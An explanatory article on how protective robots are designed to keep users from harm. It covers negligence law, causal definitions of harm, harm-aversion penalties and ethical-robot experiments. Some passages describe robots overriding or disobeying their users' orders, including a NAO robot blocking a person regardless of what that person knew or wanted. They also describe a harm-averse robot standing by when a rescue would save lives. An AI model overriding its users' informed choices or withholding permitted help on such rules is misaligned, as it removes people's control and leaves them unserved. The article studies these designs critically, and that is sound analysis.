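# A machine's duty of care: how robots are designed to keep their users alive, and when they may overrule them

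## What a duty of care is, and what it could mean for a machine

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to keep someone from foreseeable harm. The term belongs to the law of negligence, which places the obligation on people and companies. Drivers owe it to other road users, and doctors owe it to their patients. Engineers apply the same idea, often without using the term, when they build machines that protect the people who use them. Some fighter jets pull up on their own when the pilot is unconscious, and many cars brake for an obstacle the driver has not seen. The user of such a machine is the person it serves and whose orders it normally follows. The machine must not hurt the user, and it must also protect the user from dangers it did not create.

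The American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov combined a duty not to harm people with a duty to protect them in the first of his Three Laws of Robotics. The laws, which first appeared together in the story "Runaround" (1942), are rules that the fictional manufacturer builds into every robot's brain. The First Law forbids a robot to hurt people, and also to let them come to harm "through inaction". The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the first two. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), Asimov explored what could happen if the First Law lacked the clause about inaction.

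The story takes place at Hyper Base, a research station on an asteroid, where physicists sometimes have to step into a weak field of gamma radiation. A person can stay there for half an hour without injury, but the robots rush in anyway because the person might forget the time and stay for an hour. They drag the physicist out of a very weak field, which stops the work, but a slightly stronger field destroys their brains before they reach the person. Ordering them to keep out has no effect, since obedience ranks below human safety. The station therefore obtains a few robots with a shortened First Law, which forbids them to harm a human being but doesn't require them to prevent harm.

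Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's chief robot psychologist, learns of the change only after a physicist loses his temper and tells one of the altered robots to go and lose itself, and it hides among sixty-two ordinary ones. Her colleague Peter Bogert thinks the altered robots are harmless and challenges her to name one way they could hurt anybody. She describes a robot holding a heavy weight above a man. The robot may let go, because it knows it is fast and strong enough to snatch the weight away before it lands. But once the weight is falling, gravity is the active force, and the robot can change its mind and do nothing. The man would then die without the robot having broken the shortened law at either step.

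One of Calvin's tests also shows a limit of the full law. A weight falls towards a seated man while the robots watch from behind cables that they believe will electrocute them. Calvin expects the ordinary robots to run forward anyway, but none of them moves. They explain afterwards that a robot destroyed on the way cannot save the man or help anyone later. The runaway has probably talked them into this argument, but it is sound, since even an absolute duty to prevent harm applies only where prevention is possible.

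Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, read Asimov's stories as thought experiments in design and concluded that a robot under the First Law cannot avoid using judgement, because often every available action carries some risk to a person. In Asimov's earliest robot story, a robot running at full speed snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. Read literally, the First Law forbids both the blow and standing by, so the robot has to decide which harm is smaller.

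### Harming and failing to protect

Common-law courts, in England and the countries that adopted its legal tradition, have long debated when a person is liable for harm that he or she merely failed to prevent. The clause that Hyper Base removed dealt with the same kind of harm.

A claimant in negligence normally has to prove four elements, which the University of British Columbia's UBC Wiki lists as duty, breach, cause and damage. Some scholars count five because they split "cause" into whether the conduct in fact produced the harm and whether the harm is too remote from the conduct to count. Breach means falling short of what a reasonable person would have done. If the defendant is a professional, the textbook chapter *Negligence Torts* notes, the comparison is with a reasonable professional. A lifeguard who falls asleep at work, for example, breaches the duty to swimmers that comes with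 the job. But if a swimmer drowns who would have died whatever the lifeguard did, the family has no claim because the breach didn't cause the death, and if another bather rescues the swimmer unhurt, nobody has a claim because there was no damage.

A stranger on the same beach has no legal duty to rescue the swimmer. The American Law Institute's Restatement of Torts, a summary of case law that American courts often rely on, illustrates the rule with a bystander who sees a blind man about to step in front of a car. The bystander is not legally required even to call out.

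Under the general rule in English law, people must avoid making matters worse for others, but they need not protect others from a danger they did not create. Leggatt and Burrows (2024) applied this rule in *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police*. In March 2014 a driver skidded on ice and left a road in Buckinghamshire. Police officers swept up the debris and put out a "slow" sign, then removed the sign and left without dealing with the ice. About twenty minutes later another car slid on the ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car head-on, killing him. His widow sued the police and lost. Leggatt and Burrows called the officers' failure a serious dereliction of their duty to society at large, but that did not mean they owed Tindall a duty of care.

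To apply the rule, a court must compare what happened with a baseline. Leggatt and Burrows use what would have happened if the defendant had never begun the activity. By that measure, a fire brigade was liable when it switched off a working sprinkler system and the building burned down, while another brigade, which lost a chapel because it could not find enough water, was not. In a 1941 case, a public authority took so long to repair a broken sea wall that the flooding lasted 178 days, although competent workers could have closed the gap in 14. The landowners recovered nothing, because without the authority the water would have stayed at least as long. Likewise, someone who tries to save a drowning man and fails through carelessness is not liable, because he has left the man no worse off than if nobody had tried.

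This choice of baseline also resolves the problem of Calvin's falling weight. The judges discuss a driver who parks on a hill and forgets the handbrake. The relevant activity is the driving as a whole, even though forgetting the handbrake looks like an omission. Without that driving, the car would not have rolled into anything. Letting go of a weight and then not catching it likewise form one activity, without which the man would be alive. Calvin's loophole exists only for a robot that judges each moment separately and takes the weight already in the air as its starting point. A designer who sets the baseline before the robot's first move can leave out the inaction clause and still close the loophole. However, such a robot could still let a weight dropped by someone else hit the man, which a protective machine is supposed to prevent.

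People have long disputed whether the law should require strangers to help each other. Defenders of the rule that they need not help argue that such a duty invades the helper's freedom. They also argue that when many people could help, each may fairly ask why the burden should fall on them. The British judge Lord Hoffmann called this the "why pick on me?" argument. Neither argument applies easily to a machine. As far as anyone knows, a robot has no private plans that a rescue would interrupt, and a robot that serves one particular user is the obvious candidate to help that user. The freedom at stake belongs to the maker, who has to pay for the protective functions, and to the user, who may not want them.

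The rule also has exceptions, and most protective machines fall near one of them. Groninger's *No Duty to Rescue* lists five in American law. A person may have to help if they injured the victim negligently, injured the victim innocently, have a special relationship with the victim, have already taken on the rescue, or are required to help by statute. English judges recognise a similar set, including control over the source of the danger and an assumption of responsibility, which means a promise, by words or conduct, to take care of someone's safety. Two cases about emergency calls show how much such a promise matters. An ambulance service owed a duty to a woman with asthma because its call handlers had repeatedly assured her household that the ambulance was minutes away. It took forty minutes, and she suffered brain damage. In the other case, a woman phoned the police to say that her former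 partner was coming back to kill her, and she died before they arrived. The police owed her no duty because the call handler had promised only to pass the message on. A company that sells a fall alarm with the assurance that someone will always answer looks much more like the ambulance service than like the stranger on the beach.

American and English courts differ somewhat, though less than it first appears, on the duty of someone who has already begun to help. CALI's *Negligence*, an American casebook chapter, teaches that a person who starts helping must follow through with reasonable care, which is hard to square with the English treatment of the drowning man. But under the test that California applies, as Advocate's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant* sets it out, a careless helper is liable to third persons only if further conditions are met. One way to meet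 them is to show that the carelessness increased the risk.

In *Tindall*, the driver who first skidded would have gone on waving at traffic to warn it of the ice, but he stopped when the police came. Leggatt and Burrows accepted that someone who deters another rescuer from helping can make matters worse, provided that he knew or should have known that this might happen. The claim failed because the officers had no reason to think that the injured driver was warning anybody. The maker of a monitoring robot would find that defence harder to use, because it could hardly claim that it had no reason to expect relatives to stop their daily telephone calls once the robot was in the house. If the robot then misses a fall, its user may be worse off than with no robot.

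### Whose duty it is

All these cases concern people and organisations. A robot's "duty of care" can mean a legal duty of its maker or operator, a requirement on the machine's behaviour, or a moral obligation of the machine itself.

The legal duty and the behavioural requirement often diverge. A manufacturer might satisfy the law with a guard rail and a printed warning, without building any protective behaviour into the robot. A robot may also meet its specification while the manufacturer is in breach because the specification was careless. For example, it may have required the robot to watch for obstacles in front of the user, who then stepped backwards down a staircase. Asimov's First Law is a behavioural requirement, despite its name. Clarke cites the observation that Asimov's robots, unlike citizens under a statute, are physically unable to break their laws. Asimov later compared the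 Laws with the rules behind any decent tool, such as the circuit breaker, which owes nobody a duty but cuts the power when current may be leaking through a person's body.

People disagree about whether a more capable machine might owe something to its user because they disagree about what an obligation requires. On one view, it depends on conduct. If a machine can recognise a danger, weigh a person's interests and choose among responses for reasons, it does what earns a human helper praise or blame, and denying that it has an obligation looks like prejudice about what it is made of. In a story by Asimov that makes this point, a robot runs for public office and its opponent cannot prove it is a robot, because a robot under the Three Laws behaves just as a good person would. The opposing view is that an obligation binds only someone who can understand it as a reason to act and could fail to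 honour it. On this view, a mechanism that cannot disobey does not obey in the moral sense either, and blaming it is pointless because there is no one there to blame. A practical worry is that talk of the robot's obligation helps its manufacturer avoid responsibility.

People can agree on everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it owes anyone a duty of care, so observing its behaviour cannot settle the question. Engineers can still specify a protective requirement, and courts can hold a company to its legal duty, while the philosophical question remains open.

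### From a warning to a takeover

A protective intervention is anything a machine does to keep its user from harm without the user ordering it. The mildest form is a warning. A car chimes when it drifts out of its lane, and the driver is free to ignore it. A stronger form is a refusal, where the machine does not carry out an order because it predicts harm. For example, a guide robot stays at the kerb if its blind user tells it to go forward when a car is coming. The user can still let go of the handle and walk on. A takeover, such as a car braking by itself, removes the freedom to override the machine for as long as the danger lasts. The machine can also call for help, like a wristband that detects a fall and telephones a relative when the wearer does not respond. A call takes no control away from the user, but it gives another person information that the user might have preferred to keep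 private, so how it ranks among these interventions depends on what the user minds losing.

Mistaken interventions do more harm the more control the machine takes. An unneeded chime is a nuisance, but unneeded hard braking on a motorway can cause the collision that the system exists to prevent, and the maker has then made matters worse. The robots at Hyper Base went straight to a takeover every time, dragging out physicists who needed, at most, a reminder after twenty-five minutes.

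Even that reminder would require designers to answer questions that Asimov could leave to an imaginary brain. They would have to state the duty in a form a computer can evaluate, with a definition of harm, a baseline and a threshold of risk. A few laboratories have tried this with small robots modelled on the First Law. Designers would also have to decide what the machine should do when protecting users conflicts with their wishes. The physicists understood the radiation and had decided to work in it, so better prediction alone would not have settled whether the robots should respect that decision. Someone must also be responsible when a machine drags out the wrong person or fails to rescue the right one, and the maker, the operator and the user may each have grounds for blaming the others.

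## Defining harm so that a machine can compute it

Many decision-making programs choose the action with the highest expected utility. The designer gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, for how good it is for the user. For each action, the program multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, an action's expected utility is the user's chance of survival. A machine that maximises this number will protect its user whenever doing so raises that chance, but it treats a death it caused exactly like a death it failed to prevent.

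*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates the problem with two treatments for a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. A mild treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die of the disease. A risky treatment cures 80% and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so a machine that maximises expected utility ranks them equally. Richens and colleagues assert that doctors systematically prefer the mild treatment, because every patient who dies after it would have died anyway, whereas the risky treatment kills some people who would have recovered on their own.

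### Bob and the safety fence

To tell these deaths apart, a machine has to work out what would have happened if it had acted differently. Computer scientists do this with a causal model, a set of variables and equations that show how some variables depend on others. For example, an equation might set a lamp to "lit" if the switch is on and the bulb is intact. To find out what would have happened with the switch off, the program sets that variable to "off", leaves the other equations alone and recalculates.

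*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using causal models and applies the definition to a hypothetical self-driving car. The car is carrying Bob along a highway when it detects a stationary car ahead. It will hit that car within 8 seconds, but its makers assume that a driver needs 10 seconds to take control. It therefore steers into the safety fence without alerting Bob, which injures him. If it had done nothing, the collision would have injured him much more severely.

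The definition requires a utility for each outcome and a default utility, which is the level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. In Bob's case, arriving unhurt has a utility of 1, hitting the fence 0.5 and the collision 0. The default is 1 because Bob could expect to arrive unhurt. An action harms someone if the outcome is worse than the default and if taking that action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. Beckers and colleagues call this strict harm if, in addition, the alternative would not have made things worse.

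The word "caused" is difficult here because Bob would have been worse off without the swerve. Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that lets the analyst hold some facts fixed while changing the action. Bob's car never hit the stationary one. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and removes the swerve, Bob is unhurt, so the swerve caused his injury and harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because if the car had actually done nothing, the collision would have been worse.

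Keeping a fact fixed in this way deals with a well-known problem. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before being hit by a cannonball that would have killed him. A simple comparison with what would have happened without the heart attack implies that it did him no harm. But if we keep fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him, the heart attack counts as the cause of death.

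Bob also claims that he could have steered around the obstacle and escaped injury if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and the model includes "alert Bob" among the car's possible actions, the swerve strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues don't decide who is right, but their model shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about what the car could have done. A manufacturer can therefore make a takeover look better than it was by leaving a warning out of the list of possible actions.

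The same question arises when Veronica breaks Betty's arm while saving her from drowning in a river. If the only alternative was to let Betty drown, the rescue did not harm her. If Veronica could have rescued her without breaking her arm, then she harmed Betty if the default is surviving unhurt, but not if the default is drowning. Beckers and colleagues find drowning a defensible default because Betty presumably cared only about getting out alive.

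The default also distinguishes harming from failing to benefit. Leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The causal model and the utilities can be the same in both cases.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern went on to measure the amount of harm in *Quantifying Harm* (2022). They compare the actual utility *u* with the default *d* or with the utility *u′* of the alternative, whichever is lower:

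harm = max(0, min(*d*, *u′*) − *u*)

If several alternatives would have been better, the harm is the largest figure that any of them gives. Suppose the customary tip is $20, but a customer has only $5 in cash and leaves $1. The harm to the waiter corresponds to $4, because the customer could not have paid the other $15.

Minimising expected harm can lead to a different choice from maximising expected utility. Suppose that a medicine keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery either cures the patient completely or, with a small probability, kills them. Surgery has the higher expected utility. But if the patient is used to the medicine and the default utility is 0.5, the medicine causes no harm, while surgery has some expected harm however small the risk. A machine that minimised expected harm would keep the patient on the medicine permanently.

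Expected harm can also conflict with what people want. In another example, a driverless car has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident on each trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80% of the limit. If the penalty for death is large enough, the slower car causes less expected harm, yet most people prefer the faster one even when they know the figures. Beckers and colleagues therefore let the designer replace probabilities with weights, so that a very small chance of death can count as zero. They suspect that people accept higher risks from activities they consider part of a normal life. If so, the weights would reflect more than mistakes about risk. But a protective machine that used these weights would ignore the same rare dangers as its users, who may need the most help with those dangers.

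### Expected utility minus lambda times expected harm

Richens and colleagues compare each action with a baseline action instead of a default utility. Counterfactual harm is the amount by which the person would have been better off under the baseline, or zero if they would not have been. Before acting, the machine averages this amount over everything that might be true of the person:

expected harm = average of max(0, utility under the baseline − utility under the action)

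Expected benefit is the same average with the two utilities swapped. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the action's gain in expected utility over the baseline.

Richens and colleagues compare both treatments with no treatment, under which half of patients would die. The mild treatment has an expected harm of zero and an expected benefit of 0.30, because it saves 60% of the half who would have died. For the risky treatment, they assume that the allergy is equally common among patients who would have recovered and those who would have died. The treatment kills 20% of those who would have recovered, an expected harm of 0.10, and saves 80% of those who would have died, an expected benefit of 0.40. Both treatments therefore have a net benefit of 0.30, raising survival from 50% to 80%.

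To make the machine prefer the mild treatment, they subtract a penalty. The machine chooses the action with the highest value of

expected utility − λ × expected harm

where the Greek letter lambda (λ) is a number that the designer sets, called harm aversion. At λ = 0 the machine maximises expected utility as before. At λ = 1 the mild treatment scores 0.80 and the risky one 0.70.

This penalty differs from ordinary caution about risk. Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to twenty, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel everything and return the $80. An assistant that penalises variation in the return never makes the trade, whatever the size of the penalty. It either enlarges the investment or cancels it, because it treats the market's ups and downs as if it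 had caused them. A harm-averse assistant with λ above about 12 makes the trade, which leaves Alice $10 better off than the baseline whatever the market does.

They also applied the rule to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, using data from clinical trials. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% but the effect on symptoms by only 2%. With λ at 100, the recommended dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day.

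A designer cannot replace a causal model in every environment by scoring outcomes differently according to the action, for example by giving a death after the risky treatment a lower score than a death after the mild one. Richens and colleagues proved this for any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, as the objectives of standard machine learning do. For each such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the machine choose a needlessly harmful action, even if it retrains in the new conditions. An action is needlessly harmful if another action has at least the same expected utility and a lower expected harm. The theorem applies when there are at least two actions besides the baseline and when the best result of each action is better for the user than the worst result of any other.

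The proof shows that such a change exists, but not that it is likely or that the extra harm would be large. A machine that uses the rule with a positive λ never chooses a needlessly harmful action, but this guarantee follows almost directly from the definitions. It also assumes that the machine has a correct causal model of the changed environment. The guarantee holds only for the baseline the designer chose, so it would not reassure anyone who thinks the machine should have used a different one.

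### When harm aversion stops a rescue

The rule can also stop a machine from helping. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of dying if a robot leaves them alone. The robot can drag them to safety by force, which removes that danger but has a 2% chance of killing them. Dragging them raises their chance of survival from 90% to 98%.

Suppose also that the baseline is the robot doing nothing, and that the dragging is equally dangerous for everyone. The dragging then kills 2% of the 90% who would have lived, so the expected harm is 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018. Rescuing scores 0.98 − 0.018λ and standing by scores 0.90, so the robot rescues only if λ is below 0.08 ÷ 0.018, or about 4.4. At λ = 5 it stands by and ten people in every hundred die, whereas only two would die if it attempted the rescue. Richens and colleagues used values of 10 and 100 in their drug example and argued that fairly large values suit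 medicine, but at either of those values this robot would never attempt the rescue.

If the baseline is instead that the robot does its job and rescues the person, rescuing has an expected harm of zero. Standing by has an expected harm of 0.098, because 10% of people die when the robot stands by and 98% of those would have survived a rescue.

| Baseline | Expected harm of standing by | Expected harm of rescuing | The robot's choice |
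|---|---|---|---|
| The robot does nothing | 0 | 0.018 | Rescues only if λ is below about 4.4 |
| The robot does its job | 0.098 | 0 | Rescues at any λ of zero or more |

The choice between the two treatments is just as sensitive to the baseline. If the risky treatment is already standard practice and serves as the baseline, its expected harm is zero. The mild treatment has an expected harm of 0.16, because 20% of patients die after it and 80% of those would have survived the risky one. A harm-averse machine would then choose the risky treatment, which it was supposed to avoid in the example.

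### The dispute over the baseline

Beckers and colleagues object that if the baseline is to do nothing, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. They add that no treatment would then be preferable to the risky treatment, which contradicts medical practice. The risky treatment adds 0.30 to survival and causes 0.10 of harm, so under the full rule, no treatment is preferable only if λ, the weight on harm, is above 3. The objection is still serious for a protective machine, because its designer may have set a high λ to make it safe.

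Richens and colleagues reply that the baseline is an input and that doing nothing is only one possible choice. If a bystander with no duty of care leaves a patient untreated, the right comparison is with no treatment, so the bystander did not harm the patient, though he may still deserve blame for failing to help. But if a doctor leaves the same patient untreated, against guidelines that require the mild treatment, the comparison is with that treatment, which would have saved 60% of the patients who die without it. The law similarly distinguishes strangers from people who have taken on responsibility for someone.

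A baseline that includes the duty has the opposite weakness. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who correctly prescribes a medicine, to which the patient has a very rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. They think the doctor clearly harmed the patient, but the measured harm is zero if following the guidelines is the baseline. Similarly, the people the robot kills by dragging them are not counted in the harm figure, although their deaths still lower the expected utility.

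Richens and colleagues answer that no action can be worse than itself, so a zero here doesn't mean that the prescription was harmless in the ordinary sense. Anyone who wants to know what the medicine did should compare it with no medicine. This works well for an investigator, who can make several comparisons after the event. But a robot has to act on a single score, and they offer no general method for choosing its baseline. A designer who chooses "the robot does its job" must first decide what the job is, because the formula measures how far the robot falls short of its duty of care without defining that duty.

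Even a clear professional standard may not identify a single baseline. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) points out that doctors often accept several treatments as adequate for the same condition. A doctor who gives any of them meets the standard, but still causes counterfactual harm if the patient would have done better on another.

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility and consider all the alternatives together, so they don't have to choose a baseline action. If the default is a cure, they calculate that the mild treatment harms 16% of patients and the risky one 20%. By the same reasoning, with survival as the default, the expected harm in the rescue example is 0.098 for standing by and 0.02 for dragging, so a robot that minimised harm would carry out the rescue.

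Richens and colleagues think this approach finds harm where there is none. They describe an officer on a riverbank whose soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the other will if the officer does not. The officer stays where he is and the soldier dies, as he would have anyway. But if the analyst holds fixed the fact that the sharpshooter waiting for a rescue never fired, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer's inaction counts as harm.

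Richens and colleagues can also keep facts fixed, as the Batman case requires, but they let the analyst choose which causal routes to include. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the analyst too much freedom to tailor the result. However, the time needed to compute harm under their own definition is likely to grow exponentially with the number of variables. They expect most real cases to need only a few variables, but a robot moving among people may have to consider many.

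### Harm that no experiment can measure

The figure of 0.018 for the forcible rescue depends on an assumption about whom the dragging kills. If it kills only frail people who would have died anyway, the expected harm is zero and the robot rescues at any λ. If it kills only people who would have lived, the harm is 0.02 and the limit on λ falls to 4. An experiment can measure survival rates with and without rescue, but it can't distinguish these two cases, because the robot can't both rescue a person and leave the same person alone.

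For this reason, some statisticians prefer to define harm through averages. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, recommend calling a treatment harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the current standard of care. A randomised trial can test this directly. They also argue that counterfactual comparisons can rank treatments in a circle. In their invented example, untreated tuberculosis kills one-sixth of patients within a year and stays latent in the rest. Strong antibiotics cure half and leave half with extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis. Weak antibiotics cure one-sixth and leave the rest with a less resistant form.

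If doctors count only how many patients end up better or worse off, strong antibiotics are at least as good as no treatment, and weak antibiotics are at least as good as strong ones. But weak antibiotics leave between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients worse off than no treatment. Doctors who started with no treatment and switched each time a trial favoured the newer drug would end up doing more harm than if they had never switched. All three options have the same expected utility on the simple scale that Sawant and Stensrud use.

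Richens and colleagues' rule avoids this circle as long as the baseline stays fixed, because each option then receives a single score. Designers who let a machine update its baseline whenever it learns a better routine risk bringing the circle back. Using averages alone has the drawback of making the mild and risky treatments equal again. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argue that the two approaches lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. That is easy to accept when λ is zero, but people who care about the cause of death still seem likely to disagree about the two treatments with people who care only about the number of deaths.

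Researchers still use counterfactual definitions of harm for machines that learn by trial and error. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two actions and defines the harm rate as the proportion of people for whom the action that is better on average turns out worse. For the forcible rescue, the rate would be 1.8%. No harm is counted from standing by, because the definition covers only the action that is better on average.

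*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines expected harm relative to a baseline decision, as calculated from the AI system's own internal model. A system with a mistaken model could therefore calculate a low expected harm for a dangerous action.

*SEAM* (2026), a test for AI agents that operate computers, defines harm by human judgement instead of a causal formula. An action counts as harmful if a careful human reader would judge that it harms the person it is for. In each task, one page contains a fact about the person and another contains a fact about an object, and neither page is alarming by itself. For example, one page could be a medical record that lists an allergy, and the other a grocery order that includes the allergen. Human judgement works well for marking a test in advance, but a robot that has to stop a fall cannot wait for it. The robot needs a danger score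 that it can compute from its own predictions.

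## Predicting danger and stepping in: laboratory robots

A robot can compute a danger score by simulating what is about to happen. Engineers routinely test control software on simulated robots before loading it onto real ones. In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) ran the simulator while the real robot was moving. Before choosing an action, the robot tested each possible one on virtual copies of itself and a nearby person. The researchers called this a consequence engine.

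In one example, a robot and a person are both heading towards a hole. The engine lists the robot's possible next actions and simulates each one. It then gives each result two danger scores, one for the robot and one for the person. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means a probable fall into the hole, which counts as fatal.

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person | Predicted result |
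|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the person falls into the hole |

Finally, a rule determines the robot's action. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action with the lowest danger score for the person. Here the person scores 4 if the robot moves ahead right and 10 if it does anything else, so the robot chooses the collision, although standing still would have kept it perfectly safe.

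The rule puts the person's safety entirely above the robot's. Taken literally, it would send the robot into the hole to lower the person's score from 4 to 3. If the robot can't affect the person's safety, it protects itself, much as Asimov's robots did behind the electrified cables. The rule has no baseline, so an injury the robot causes counts the same as one it allows. It also handles probability crudely, because someone almost certain to fall and someone who will fall two times out of three would both score 10.

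Winfield and his co-authors did not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical, and Winfield himself considered it "not very" ethical. In 2015 he reported on the website Robohub that the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper thought the word was fair in a limited sense, since the robot evaluates actions by their consequences.

### One robot in danger, then two

The team tested the idea with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. The hole was a virtual square of 60 by 60 cm. A second e-puck played the person. It drove straight ahead and steered away from obstacles, but it could not detect the hole. The team gave the rescuing robot the hole's position in advance, and a motion-tracking system tracked the other robot's position for it.

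The engine started again every half second and simulated the next 10 seconds. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could cover 300 seconds, enough to test about 30 actions for 10 seconds each. Each action was a move to a different point on a grid around the hole and the robot's goal. Because there were so many actions, the team replaced the if-then rule with a score made by adding several terms. A point scored well if it was near the goal and badly if it led into the hole. When the simulation showed the other robot in danger, a stronger term in the sum favoured points close to that robot.

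On its own, the rescuer always drove safely around the hole to its goal. When the second robot headed for the hole, the rescuer left its route and drove into the second robot's path, making that robot swerve away. This worked in every run that Winfield and colleagues reported. The engine calculated the second robot's future path as a straight line at constant speed. This was not quite accurate, but the engine made a new prediction every half second, so its errors shrank as the two robots came closer.

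The same straight-line assumption would work less well with people. In 10 seconds the second e-puck travelled about 70 cm, while a person at walking pace covers more than ten metres and may well turn or stop on the way. A robot that projected every walker's path straight ahead for that long would often intervene needlessly. The rescue also carried unusually little risk. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, noted that the score of 4 stood for obstacle avoidance, with no collision. The trials therefore did not test a rescue that might itself injure someone, which is where the definitions of harm differ.

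The team then added a third robot as a second "person", which started as far from the hole as the first. Winfield reported in *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), also on Robohub, that in 33 runs the rescuer saved one "person" 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

In those 14 runs the rescuer had time to save one of the two robots, but it switched between them until it was too late to save either. It set off towards one, detected the danger to the other and turned towards that one instead. The engine started afresh every half second, which had corrected its errors in the simpler trial but now let the robot abandon a rescue it had just begun.

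The successful runs depended on noise in the robots' starting positions and times, which were never precisely the same. If both robots had come into danger at exactly the same moment, the rescuer would have had no basis for choosing between them. Because of the noise, the engine sometimes detected one danger first. The rescuer dealt with that one and could then go to the second robot if enough time remained.

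Winfield and colleagues left out a rule for choosing which of the two to rescue, because they thought it should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a good reason not to program a preference for, say, the younger of two people, but a weaker reason to leave out a rule that the robot should finish a rescue once it has begun. Such a rule favours nobody in advance, and it would probably have saved one robot in most of the runs where the rescuer dithered and both were lost.

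### When the person gives an order

Asimov's robots also had to obey orders, which the e-pucks could not receive. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) reports four experiments that added spoken orders, using NAO robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall. The simulation and scoring ran in an "ethical layer", a separate program that checks the actions the robot's ordinary controller proposes and can replace them. An earlier version, *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), argued that engineers could inspect such a layer separately from the rest of the robot, and that different users might want different settings.

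One NAO again played the person. The arena contained two tables, A and B, and the experimenters designated one as dangerous. The helper used the "person's" gaze to work out which table it was heading for. It then compared up to five destinations: the two tables and three points along the predicted path. Both robots stopped automatically when they came within half a metre of each other, so the helper could protect the "person" by standing in its way. The helper also walked more than twice as fast as the "person".

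The helper calculated the person's safety from *d*, the predicted final distance in metres between the person and the dangerous table:

safety = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

This gives about 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.99 at 75 cm. If the predicted safety was above 0.75, which corresponds to about 36 cm, the helper ranked the action by its own safety and by whether it was obeying its orders. At 0.75 or below, only the person's safety counted. The helper switched to a new action only if the best option beat the next best by at least 0.2, which reduces needless changes of plan.

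In the first experiment, the helper was heading for the dangerous table without an order, and the ethical layer sent it to the safe one. In the second, the "person" ordered it to the dangerous table, and it went. In the third, the "person" walked towards the dangerous table, and the helper blocked its path, getting closer to the table than the "person" did. The fourth repeated the third, except that the "person" first ordered the helper to go to the safe table. The helper disobeyed until it had stopped the "person" from reaching the dangerous table, then went to the safe one.

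The conflict was mild because the order concerned only where the helper should go, and the "person" never told it to get out of the way. Such an order would have made no difference under the scoring rule, since obedience stops counting once the person's predicted safety falls to 0.75. The helper would have blocked a user who knew about the danger and still wanted to reach the table, just as it would have blocked one who didn't know. Its model of the person included only the wish to have orders followed, and nothing about what the person knew. A NAO robot played the person, so the helper had no real wishes to overrule.

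### Proving what the robot will do

No number of successful trials can show that a robot will never make the wrong choice. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, therefore used model checking, in which a program tests whether a stated property holds in every possible course of events in a system. The physical world has too many possible states for this, so they recreated the scene on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two simulated people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

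They also rewrote the engine so that it first kept only the actions with the least bad outcome for the people, and among these, the ones least bad for the robot. The robot then took the remaining action that brought it closest to its goal.

Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reached its goal. They also proved that if the robot believed that a person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, that person did not fall into the hole. They could not prove that nobody ever fell, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the person it needed to reach.

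The condition matters because it concerns what the robot believes. On the grid, the software supplied correct information about every danger. A real robot with a faulty sensor could fail to notice a person at the edge, and the property would still hold even if the person fell. The proof also worked for both people only because of the layout. Whenever they moved towards the hole at the same time, the hole lay between the robot and the second person, so the robot never had to choose between two people it could save.

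The proof does not cover the program that drove the e-pucks. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the verification involved converting that program's numerical scores into logical reasoning about how bad an outcome was and who suffered it. A proof that a robot follows its rule also cannot show that the rule is good. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) cites a proposal to test this with an "ethical Turing test", which compares the machine's choice in a dilemma with the choice an ethicist would make.

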